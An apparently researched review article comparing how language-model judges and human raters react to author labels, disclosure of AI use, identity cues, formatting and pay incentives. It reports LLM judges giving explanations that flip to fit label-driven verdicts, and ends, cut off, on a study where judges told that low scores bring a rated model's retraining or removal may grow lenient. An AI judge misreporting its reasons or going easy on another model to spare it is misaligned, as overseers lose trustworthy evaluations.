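To find out how common such reversals are, Haverals and Martin ran a larger experiment with models only. Fourteen models each rewrote the story in all thirty styles, then judged all the rewrites against Queneau's versions. Reversing the true labels shifted verdicts by 25.8 points towards the text labelled human. In 5,846 cases, a model explained its verdict on the same two texts under both sets of labels, and in 32.5% of these cases its verdict changed. Given the net shift, about 29 verdicts in 100 must have moved towards the text with the human label and about 3 in 100 away from it.

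Three other language models then sorted the explanations by the criteria mentioned, without seeing the labels. As a check, two researchers independently coded 98 of the cases. They agreed well on whether an explanation mentioned formal rules, vocabulary or clarity, but much less well on naturalness and novelty. When both of a model's explanations discussed formal rules, the model used the rules to favor different texts in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for clarity. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash credited a poem with the 5-7-5 syllable pattern of a haiku when it was labeled as human-written. The poem had four lines and didn't follow the pattern, whereas Queneau's did.

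The explanations aren't independent evidence of bias, because the models wrote them after choosing. Once a verdict flipped, the argument for it more or less had to flip too. At least one criterion changed sides in 96% of the cases with a changed verdict and in only about 1% of the others. The finding matters more to people who read a model judge's explanation to check its verdict, because an argument about syllables doesn't show them that the label may have determined the verdict.

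People gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether theirs would also have changed sides.

### Are the models really more biased than people?

The gap between the two shifts is 20.6 points. If the three runs of each model count as one, the 95% interval for the gap is about 13 to 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The result also doesn't depend on a few extreme models. On Cohen's $h$, which allows for different starting rates, people scored 0.28 and the models scored between 0.40 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 1.50 (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Treating the 13 models as a sample of model judges in general gives an average of about 0.73, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.92. Llama 4 Maverick may be no more biased than people, because it gave only about 90 verdicts per condition and its score could be off by 0.3 or more. Haverals and Martin's claim that every model substantially exceeded the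 people is therefore a little too strong.

Queneau's fame could have inflated the models' shift more than people's, because 69% of the people didn't know his book, whereas his name was probably in the models' training data. But the models' shift was about as large under plainer labels that didn't name him, so fame isn't the main cause of their bias. People never saw the plainer labels. To close the gap with the models, removing his name would have to make people's shift about two and a half times as large, which is hard to believe.

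The models may also have recognized Queneau's text and had reason to disbelieve the reversed labels. That would have made their measured shift too small, so it can't explain why the models shifted more than people did.

Careless answers are a more serious worry, because a coin flip pulls the human shift towards zero. If the people who paid attention were exactly as biased as the models, the share of coin flips would have to be

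$$1 - \frac{13.7}{34.3} \approx 60\%$$

The attention checks make it very unlikely that 60% of the final sample were guessing. If guessers fail both checks a quarter of the time, Haverals and Martin would have excluded about 111 people to end up with such a sample, and they excluded 22. The earlier estimate of 12% guessers would raise the human shift only to about 15.6 points.

The lipogram also tests the coin-flip explanation. If 60% of the answers were coin flips, about 30% of people would have chosen GPT-4's text by chance, even if every attentive reader rejected it. Only 6 of 33 people chose it under reversed labels. A result that low would still occur about 9% of the time, so this exercise alone can't rule out the coin-flip explanation. The other exercises don't help much either. With about 31 people per group, the shift for a single exercise has a standard error of about 13 points,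 so the largest human shifts, between 31 and 33 points, are no further from the average than we would expect by chance. The case against the coin-flip explanation therefore rests on the attention checks.

People who pass an easy check may still guess on a hard question. Someone who reads both passages carefully may not know which is the better "Dog Latin" and click at random. Such guesses would lower the human shift but wouldn't make it misleading, because a reader who ignores the label and guesses when unsure is less biased than one who falls back on the label. People who simply follow the label would raise the measured shift, so the attentive participants may have been even less biased than 13.7 points suggests.

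The comparison is therefore fairly solid for these texts and models, which date from before mid-2025. It is less clear how well the human figure applies to other groups of raters. About 98% of the participants reported a university degree and 59% read every day, so they probably had more practice at judging prose than the average crowd worker.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

Haverals and Martin kept GPT-4 out of the panel of 13 judges, so the AI label always named a model other than the one judging. The models may therefore have shifted because they mark down AI writing in general, or because they mark down only the work of other models.

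Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied the difference with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and no human participants. Thirty times, each model picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Every selection uses sentences from the same list, so a judge can't recognize its own writing style.

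Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. This could mean that some models choose better ingredients. Once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the models' average preference for their own selections fell to zero.

In the labeled test, the researchers told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label averaged 4.9, and those with the other label averaged 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. All ten judges favored the "own" label. Compared with unlabeled scores, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them.

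Both labels credit an AI, but they moved the scores in opposite directions, so at least part of what looks like prejudice against AI work may be prejudice against other models' work. We don't know how large that part is, because Chae and colleagues included no human label. The experiment also has no equivalent with human raters. People often rate their own work generously, but to learn whether they react as strongly as the models, researchers would have to tell some participants, falsely, that they had made a selection.

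### The author's name in a file name

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used a less obtrusive label. He had three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, score the writing quality of texts from 0 to 10, and he changed only the file name. Some names credited a person, some credited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and one, "Document", credited no one. The service that connected him to the models cut off file names, so he put them in the prompt. This experiment, too, had no human raters.

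Popov began with four documents he had written and collected 152 scores for each combination of model, document and label. He writes that Sonnet preferred documents with an AI label to those with a human one, but his comparison group combines documents that carried his first name with those that named no author. His other figures imply that Sonnet scored the AI labels about the same as his first name, and both about 0.25 points above the plain "Document". Compared with his first name, AI labels lowered Sol's scores by about 0.15 points and Argon's by about 0.25.

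In a second experiment, the same models scored 90 texts written by language models. All three scored texts with AI labels 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names.

These penalties look negligible next to a shift of 34 points, but the scales are very different. When Sol scores the same document repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Suppose it scores two equally good texts once each, and the AI label on one of them costs 0.11 points. The chance that the text with the human label gets the higher score is

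$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.11}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.15}\right) \approx 70\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Reversing the labels would then move Sol's choices by about 40 points, from 30% to 70%. The same calculation gives about 21 points for Sonnet and 27 for Argon. Real pairs are seldom exactly equal, so real shifts would be smaller, and a model that sees both texts together may weigh the labels differently. Still, small penalties on a 10-point scale are no sign that newer models are free of the bias.

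The penalties also varied a lot from text to text. Sonnet gave Popov's essay about chess 0.77 points more when a rival company's model appeared in the file name than when the file had no author's name, but it gave his teaching assignment 0.11 points less. The effect of a label also depended on how the text reached the model. In a small check with Sonnet on one sample exam answer, crediting Claude raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 under the original set-up. When Popov sent the same text through Anthropic's own software, the label had no effect (5.57 without it and 5.58 with it), and when he uploaded it as a file, the score fell from 4.77 to 4.49. One document is weak evidence, but a bias measured in one set-up may not carry over to another. Popov suspects that people's biases also depend on the text, but Haverals and Martin's groups are too small to show how people's shifts vary between exercises.

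### Authors who disclose their use of AI

Many authors now have to state how they used AI, so raters increasingly see true labels of how much of the work AI did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, requires such a statement in every paper submitted for 2027. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 of those papers and replaced only the statement. They had six AI reviewers fill in the conference's review form for each version. One was Jev, a typed decision model, and the other five were recent language models from Anthropic and Google. The study had no human reviewers.

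Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, ran a similar test with people only. They collected 407 short essays and stories from crowd workers, some of whom wrote alone, some of whom used ChatGPT to edit their drafts, and some of whom let ChatGPT write the first draft. Another 786 crowd workers rated these texts from 1 to 5 stars, and about half of them learned how the author had used ChatGPT.

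The table compares the two studies by the AI's stated role and shows how ratings changed when raters learned of it. For the AI reviewers, the change is relative to a statement that the authors used no AI.

| Stated role of AI | People (Li and colleagues) | AI reviewers (Leysen and colleagues), scale of 0 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | No significant change | Used as the baseline |
| Edited or polished the text | Lower for stories, no significant change for essays | −0.07 to +0.13, none significant |
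| Wrote the draft (people) or ran the experiments and drafted the paper (AI reviewers) | Lower for both | −0.48 to +0.03, significant for Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon |
| Did all the work | Not tested | −0.22 to −4.12, significant for all |

In both studies the penalty grew with the AI's share of the work. People and models may therefore be responding to the same thing, though the texts, scales and raters differ too much to show which group is harsher. The paired labels didn't show whether people mark AI writing down or give human writing a bonus. Li and colleagues found that learning an author had worked alone didn't significantly change people's ratings, which suggests that they mark AI writing down.

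The size of the human penalty depended on the rater. For essays that ChatGPT drafted, people who were confident in their own writing took off 0.32 stars, and less confident people took off 0.23. People who knew little about ChatGPT took off 0.39 stars, while those who knew it well made no significant deduction. The data are from 2024 and the drafts came from GPT-3.5, so the human penalty may have shrunk as more people became used to such tools. Disclosing the AI's involvement also made people disagree more about the same text, for both AI-drafted essays and AI-edited stories.

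Other experiments on people show that disclosing AI use does not always hurt how people judge a text. Leysen and colleagues describe one from 2026 in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, generated by a model, or edited by a model. Experts who were told how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, and they most often chose the edited version. In an experiment on news headlines, the label "AI-generated" hurt mainly when readers took it to mean that no human had been involved.

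### Does the order of reviewing and rating matter?

Leysen and colleagues had the five language models give ratings both directly and after writing a review with strengths and weaknesses. When they wrote the review first, all five gave a smaller penalty for the statement that an AI agent had run the experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty fell from 0.14 points to 0.03 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.48 to 0.32. For the statement that AI had done everything, Flash's fell from 4.12 to 0.51.

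In the Queneau experiment, the models chose first. If they had analyzed the two passages before choosing, their shift might have been smaller and closer to people's. The shift might also have been larger, since some prompts that ask for reasoning increase other biases, such as GPT-4o's preference for longer answers. People who have to justify their ratings don't necessarily ignore labels either. Li and colleagues asked every rater to write a few sentences justifying their rating, though only after giving it, and still found a penalty.

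### When a small penalty rejects a paper

For AI help with writing, code or research, Leysen and colleagues found no significant change in any reviewer's rating. The confidence intervals rule out a penalty larger than 0.21 points on the 10-point scale, but a smaller penalty could still matter.

The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's judgment, then changed the statement in one accepted paper at a time to say that an AI agent had run the experiments. A second review can lead to a rejection even when the statement is unchanged, so they subtracted the rejections that a second review alone would cause. Sonnet's penalty of 0.19 points led to the rejection of an additional 18% of the accepted papers. Jev's penalty was only 0.11 points when the researchers used its most likely rating, but it still led to the rejection of an additional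 13%. The results for ordinary AI help don't rule out penalties this small.

The outcome also depends on how the conference converts the reviewer's answer into a score. When Leysen and colleagues used Jev's average rating, weighted by its probabilities, the additional rejections rose to 77%. The average takes 111 different values instead of at most six, so many accepted papers are just above the cutoff and a small drop gets them rejected.

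A reviewer who trusts AI-run experiments less isn't necessarily biased. Readers of a paper can't see every step of the work, so if AI agents make more mistakes than people, a statement that AI ran the experiments is evidence of a higher risk of hidden errors. This reasoning doesn't apply to the lipogram, where everything a rater needs is on the page. Leysen and colleagues reply that a doubtful reviewer should check the code and data instead of lowering the score. That is reasonable, but their reviewers received only the paper. The statement that AI did everything was also the only statement of AI use that omitted the authors' promise to take responsibility, which may explain part of the penalty.

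Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They do mention a study of news articles by Cheong and colleagues (2025), in which people and two language models both rated an article slightly lower when a line disclosed AI help, but the study also varied the author's demographics.

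## Cues about the author's gender, race or first language

An author label can also reveal the author's race or gender. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, varied the race and gender shown in the author profile beside a news article, as well as the statement about AI help, to test whether disclosing such help hurts some authors more than others. The AI models favored certain groups of authors, and the human raters apparently didn't.

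### One article, eighteen author profiles

Cheong and colleagues used a human-written health article and varied the profile of its supposed author. The profile gave a photo, name, pronouns and short biography, which presented the author as Asian, Black or White and as a man, a woman or non-binary. Half of the 18 versions also said that AI tools had helped. Each of 1,970 participants saw one version and rated the article from 1 to 7 on trustworthiness, comprehensiveness, writing quality and how likely they were to share it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each rated every version under 70 prompts, for 1,260 ratings per model. In a pilot, each person had seen several articles by different authors, and participants quickly worked out the purpose. With one article each, only 1.1% guessed it.

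A line disclosing AI help lowered the article's score by less than 0.15 points among people and both models. Without that line, GPT-4o-mini scored the article 0.137 points higher when it was attributed to a Black author than to an Asian one, and Qwen scored it 0.133 points higher when it was attributed to a woman than to a man. Both differences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help. Among people, the penalty for AI help didn't differ significantly between groups of authors.

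This is weak evidence that people and models differ. The test for people covered only whether the AI penalty depended on the author's identity, and the sample may have been too small to reveal a preference as large as the models'. About 328 people saw an author of each race without the AI line. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two races would have a margin of error of about 0.15 points, which is larger than GPT-4o-mini's preference. The experiment had perhaps a 40% chance of detecting a preference that size in people, and less if the author's race could affect only the 78% who later remembered it.

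The models also rated only one article, and the biographies conveyed expertise as well as identity. Photos and names alone had made too little impression in the pilot, so the researchers added pronouns and areas of expertise linked to the author's identity, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities. A rater could reasonably trust a health article more if its author knows about healthcare, so GPT-4o-mini's preference for Black authors may partly be a preference for relevant expertise.

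### When the writing itself reveals the author

If only the name or photo attached to a text changes, a change in the rating can only come from the name or photo. Dialect, slang and errors typical of second-language writers can also signal identity, but their effect is harder to test because they change the text itself. Suppose a student answers the question about lead in tap water with "Boiling is killing the germs but the lead, it stays in water." The sentence suggests a non-native speaker, but it is also a bit harder to read than the standard version. A lower mark could reflect prejudice, a fair judgment of the English, or both.

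An experiment can tell raters to ignore the language of an answer, so that any remaining penalty for it breaks the instructions. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing ("2x is becoming 8"). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 10 and were explicitly told not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

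In mathematics and programming, the models mostly followed their instructions. In essays, Llama deducted 1.35 points for non-native phrasing and 1.90 for informal language, while Qwen deducted 0.90 and 1.20. Llama and Qwen deducted only 0.60 and 0.30, respectively, for grammatical errors, so the number of mistakes alone doesn't explain the larger penalties. Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's $d$ of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. This mainly shows that nearly every essay lost about the same amount, because they divided by the standard deviation of the penalties, about 0.45 points.

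No people rated the altered essays, and a teacher with the same instructions might also have taken off a point, since an argument can lose force when rewritten in slang. The experiment does show that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough, at least for these two models and 20 essays.

### Real essays by non-native writers

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) instead used 5,592 real essays on six topics from PERSUADE, a public collection of writing by American school students. Trained human raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay.

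GPT-4o guessed gender for only 8% of the essays, but about 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed first language for nearly every essay and was right 82% of the time on average. Always answering "native" would have done better, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. On the topic of grades for extracurricular activities, only 37 of the 807 writers were non-native, so GPT-4o must have labeled at least 150 native speakers as non-native. It did better than always answering "native" only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native (86% against 75%).

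The researchers then compared GPT-4o's scores with the human ones. The table gives the average errors implied by their regression over all six topics.

| Writer | GPT-4o identified the first language correctly | GPT-4o got it wrong or was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speaker | 0.29 points | 0.46 points |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 points | 0.37 points |

Non-native writers whom GPT-4o recognized as non-native got the least accurate scores. Yang and colleagues don't state whether these scores were too high or too low. The errors they report are signed, since some single-topic averages are negative, but the paper doesn't define which sign means a score was too low.

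A comparison by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops standardized tests, suggests the marks were too low. ETS researchers had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays from the same collection, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Ryan General (2024), in *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading*, reports average scores of 2.8 from GPT-4o and 3.7 from people. If GPT-4o also marked more harshly than people in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the recognized non-native writers lost about 0.4 points more than the recognized native speakers. This is a guess, because the prompts differed.

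Even then, something other than recognition may have lowered the scores. GPT-4o presumably recognizes non-native writers by their errors and unusual phrasing, so those it recognizes are likely to have more of both, and it may simply deduct more for these features than human raters do. To separate the two explanations, researchers could label half the copies of each essay "native speaker" and the other half "non-native speaker". The numbers are also small. Two thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning, and the effect was reversed on one of the other topics.

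The ETS figures show that a group difference can arise without any response to identity. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from people and 3.2 from GPT-4o, which didn't see their race. That gap of 1.1 points compares with 0.9 for all students. GPT-4o was especially harsh on good essays and gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that people had given a 5. Across these averages, each extra point from people corresponded to about two thirds of a point from GPT-4o, and a marker like that lowers scores more for any group that writes well. The Hechinger Report warns that the study doesn't prove bias against Asian Americans.

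In both comparisons the human scores also serve as the correct answers, so any bias in them would show up as GPT-4o's error.

### Student profiles and what teachers do

Stated profiles also affect feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 essays by eighth graders with a line about the student, such as that the student was Black, had a learning disability or was still learning English. The models gave these students more praise and less substantive criticism than they gave for the same essays with no description or with one such as "The student is White". The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers used only names, such as Lakisha or Emily.

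Teachers do something similar. Tan and colleagues summarize research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist. The teachers and the models judged different work in separate studies, so this comparison shows at most that both lean the same way. The prompt also gave the models a reason to use the student's profile by asking for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". Ignoring the learning disability would arguably have meant not following the prompt.

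In *Racist or just biased?* (2024), on Punya Mishra's blog, an education researcher describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher scores when the prompt described the student as Black, but lower scores when the student had "attended an inner-city school". He and his colleagues then compared two versions of a passage, one mentioning rap and the other classical music. All five models they tried gave the rap version a lower average score, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100. The blog's table marks only GPT-4 Turbo's difference as significant. All five differences would point the same way by chance about 6% of the time, so a small bias is plausible but not established.

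*Teacher Biases and AI*, a trial on the economics registry, may soon provide more evidence on marking. Teachers mark the same handwritten script under randomly assigned student names. A third work alone, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant that is secretly either fair or harsh. The design would show how names affect teachers' marks and whether AI help changes that effect, but it includes no marks by the chatbot alone.

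### Résumés with different names

Hiring has the best human evidence, because economists have sent employers fictitious applications with distinctively Black and White names for more than twenty years. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this method to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, with only the name differing within each pair, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to calling each candidate back. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favored White candidates or men.

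| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03, not significant |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14, not significant | +0.11, not significant |

Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's racial gap with the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a 2022 field experiment, in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White candidates, and Llama 3.1 8B favored Black candidates by 3.01 points.

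The two sets of results can be compared in direction but not in size, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 was more biased than employers. The companies had limited interview slots and many other applicants, while the model could approve every applicant. Employers also call back few applicants, and a gap of a few percentage points is proportionally larger when the rate is low. In the original experiment of this kind, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, the callback rate was 6.5% for Black names and about 9.7% for White names, an odds ratio of 1.55.

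The direction of GPT-3.5's gender bias isn't certain either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, a test with real anonymized résumés, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. In Gao and colleagues' test it favored men. The two tests used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different prompts, but if the set-up can reverse a model's bias, a trend whose only 2023 model is GPT-3.5 isn't very secure.

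### Recruiters and GPT-4o mini on the same candidates

Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, come closest to a direct comparison in hiring. They paid 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two candidates for each of ten jobs, under the pretext of testing a new platform. The candidates were similar in education, experience and age, and in most pairs one was a woman, a Venezuelan migrant, or gay or lesbian. GPT-4o mini then judged the same candidates in three roles. As a "Robot" it received only the task, as an "Avatar" it also impersonated a particular recruiter, and as a "Clone" it impersonated the recruiter and saw only the screens that recruiter had opened. A fourth set of choices was random.

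The researchers scored everyone by how often they agreed with a benchmark that represents the AI's typical choice. They used a method from exam design, in which the chance that a recruiter with trait $\theta$ picks the same candidate as the benchmark is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

In an exam, $b$ would be the question's difficulty and $a$ how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here $\theta$ measures how machine-like a recruiter's choices are. Robots scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average person, Avatars 1.53 and Clones 0.80, while the random team scored 0.30 below. Clones were much closer to people than Avatars were, so part of the gap between recruiters and the AI probably comes from people opening only some of the files.

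The distribution of human scores looked most like a mixture of 89% random choosers and 11% Robots. Abril and colleagues suggest this may be fair, since two equally good candidates should each win half the time. But the score measures only agreement with the AI. A recruiter who always rejects the migrant would also look random if the AI chose the migrant in half of the pairs. People and the AI judged the same files, but the main results don't compare how often each chose the women, migrants or gay candidates, so they can't show which was more biased.

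### Overcorrection

Cheong and colleagues suggest that training to avoid prejudice overcorrected their models, making them favor groups that people often disfavor. Gao and colleagues similarly explain the newer models' preference for Black candidates. A preference opposite to people's is still a bias when the files are identical. One could object that a Black applicant who built the same record despite discrimination is probably the stronger candidate, but a manager who believes this should say so openly, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned this way.

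Whether a model has overcorrected depends on how people judge the same material. Cheong and colleagues' participants showed no clear prejudice for the models to reverse. Gao and colleagues give a human benchmark for race but not for gender, so the newer models' preference for women might reverse a human bias or exaggerate one. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT models choosing between immigrants slightly preferred women, and so did people.

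The cause is also uncertain because neither team varied how a model was trained. Gao and colleagues see a trend in OpenAI's models, which favored White candidates in 2023, Black candidates in 2024 and neither in 2026. They attribute it to better alignment training. But Llama 3.1 8B favored Black candidates by 3 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model released four months later, showed no clear preference, so size may matter as much as release date.

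Models also differ in which group they favor. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), models reviewed the same research papers under different author names, and Llama 3.1 8B favored men while Mistral Small favored women. A University of Washington team (2024) found that three models ranking résumés preferred White-associated names 85% of the time. These ranking models may behave differently from chatbots that decide whom to call back. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes similar results for embedding models, which turn texts into numbers to measure how similar they are. It reports that the ranking also depended on how common a name is. Such models could keep preferring White names without having anything like an opinion about the candidate.

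Even within a single model, the direction of gender bias can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), an experiment by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but treated the sexes about equally when choosing whom to lay off or evict. Deleting the gender field reduced the preference for women but did not remove it, probably because the names remained.

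Overcorrection may also be limited to stated identities. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models expressed positive stereotypes about speakers of African American English when asked directly, but negative ones when only the dialect hinted at the speaker's race. ChatGPT 3.5's higher scores for "Black" and lower ones for "inner-city school" fit the same pattern. If this pattern is common, an employer or school that tests a model by swapping names could find no bias, or a bias in favor of minority applicants, while the model marks down the same people for how they write.

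## Formatting and generous scoring

Chatbots often write in markdown, symbols that display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Unlike an author's name, this formatting can make an answer easier to read, so the model judges' preference for it may not be a bias. To check, *Judging the Judges* had two people judge some of the same pairs.

### Two readers and thirty pairs

Each pair presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The author and a volunteer each judged the same 30 pairs in a random order, choosing the answer they would rather read and use. A second volunteer clicked "Response 1" all 30 times, so the author excluded those choices. The table adds a rough 95% interval for the gap between each AI judge and the two people.

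| Rater | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie | Gap to people, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people together | 57% | 43% | 0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | +40 (26 to 54) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | +33 (17 to 50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | +27 (8 to 45) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | +17 (−4 to 37) |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | −3 (−25 to 18) |

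The study's margin of error for the human figure is about plus or minus 13 points, so the two people's underlying rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Even 70% would be well below the rates of the Gemini models and Claude. Llama's gap from the human rate could be due to chance, but Llama declared seven ties and chose prose only once, while the people declared no ties. If a tie counts as half a choice, Llama's rate rises to 85% and its gap to 28 points. Counted the same way, GPT-4o's rate equals the human rate, but the interval is far too wide to establish a match.

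The 13-point margin is also calculated as if 60 different readers had given the 60 verdicts. Using the same 30 pairs twice matters little, because the two people agreed on only 53% of them, about as often as chance would predict. Having only two readers is the bigger problem. If a third of all readers almost always preferred markdown, a sample of two would include none of them 44% of the time. One of the two was the author, who knew what the experiment was testing. The data therefore support the claim that four of the judges favored markdown more than these two people did, but they are weak evidence about readers in general.

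Another difference is that people saw bold type and bullet points, while the language models received the asterisks and number signs that produce them. Over all 50 pairs, the AI judges' preference for markdown was strongest on mathematics, factual questions and coding, and weakest on creative writing, where Claude had no preference. The author concedes that headings and lists may make technical answers better. Thirty pairs over five topics are too few to show whether people also like markdown more in technical answers.

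### What 137,000 French votes add

A much larger human sample comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two unnamed models, as on Arena. *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,113 of these votes. It estimates how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

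Of the formatting features, bold text had the strongest link with winning. It was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 54% chance. That equals about 30 Elo points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's October list. Headings, lists and emoji had smaller effects. An answer with one standard deviation more of all four would win about 59% of the time, or about 55% with length and language also held constant. These figures are close to the 57% from the two readers, which makes it more plausible that people like formatting only mildly. The comparison is indirect, because the gap between full markdown and plain prose may be larger than one standard deviation, and no model judged the French pairs.

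The formatting in these answers wasn't varied experimentally, so voters may have been responding to something that tends to accompany it, such as better organization. If the preference for formatting were pure bias, removing its influence should make the ranking a better guide to ability. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed it, Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, but the adjusted rankings didn't clearly agree better with outside benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that the preference is reasonable, because those benchmarks measure different things from what voters judge.

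### When the rating sets someone's pay

A model seems to avoid the bias that people have toward generous scoring. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) hired crowd workers to type the text shown in hard-to-read images. Each worker saw 10 pages of 10 images, with a time limit that varied by page. Other crowd workers acted as supervisors. A supervisor saw how many images a worker had got right on one random page, along with the average (42.5%) and spread over 780 workers. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100, with instructions that the rating should reflect the percentage correct on all 10 pages.

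Some supervisors also learned that the worker would receive $1 plus $2 times the rating divided by 100. This pay formula is the cue, since it contains no information about the worker's performance.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper by Rilke and Sliwka (2026) for the labor economics network IZA, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate the same workers with the same instructions, including the sentence about pay. People rated a worker 9.7 points higher when they knew about the bonus (95% interval about 4 to 15). GPT-5-mini's ratings changed by −0.05 points (95% interval about −0.2 to 0.1). That result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of even half a point, so this is one of the few cases where the data show that a model avoids a human bias.

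GPT-5-mini rated a worker with 3 correct images out of 10 at about 36. People rated such a worker at about 35.5 on average without the bonus and 45 with it, and the higher rating earned the worker another 19 cents.

GPT-5-mini's ratings nearly all follow one formula:

$$\text{rating} = 42.5 + 0.525 \times (\text{percentage on the page} - 42.5)$$

It moved each worker about halfway from the page's result to the average, which is sensible because a very high or low result on a single page is partly luck. If every image were equally hard, the best factor would be about 0.55, and varying time limits lower it somewhat. Without the bonus, supervisors followed nearly the same line on average, but individuals varied widely around it.

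### How much more accurate was the model?

Rilke and Sliwka measure accuracy by the rating error, the absolute difference between the rating and the worker's true percentage over all 10 pages. The table shows the average errors calculated from their regressions.

| | People, no bonus | GPT-5-mini, no bonus | People, bonus | GPT-5-mini, bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The page shows the worker's true percentage | 12.9 | 4.0 | 17.2 | 4.6 |
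| The page is off by 10 points | 17.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 8.2 |

The model's lead was 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 with it, so most of the lead comes from the scatter in people's ratings, not from generosity. Averaging several supervisors' ratings would remove much of that scatter but none of the generosity. The paper calls the increase in the lead under the bonus significant, but the p-value is about 0.053, so it is significant only at the 10% level.

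The model's ratings stayed strict when it was told about the bonus, but the task left little room for generosity because the prompt supplied a number, an average and a rule for what the rating should mean. A manager who rates a colleague's leadership has much more room. Rilke and Sliwka didn't test the bonus on a task like that, and they used only one model.

### Judges that know what happens to a model

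There is some evidence that models become more lenient when the verdict is a matter of judgment. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open models label 1,520 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. In three of the four conditions, the prompt included a consequence for the rated model. Low scores would lead to retraining in one condition and permanent removal in another, and high scores would lead to release to millions of users in the third.

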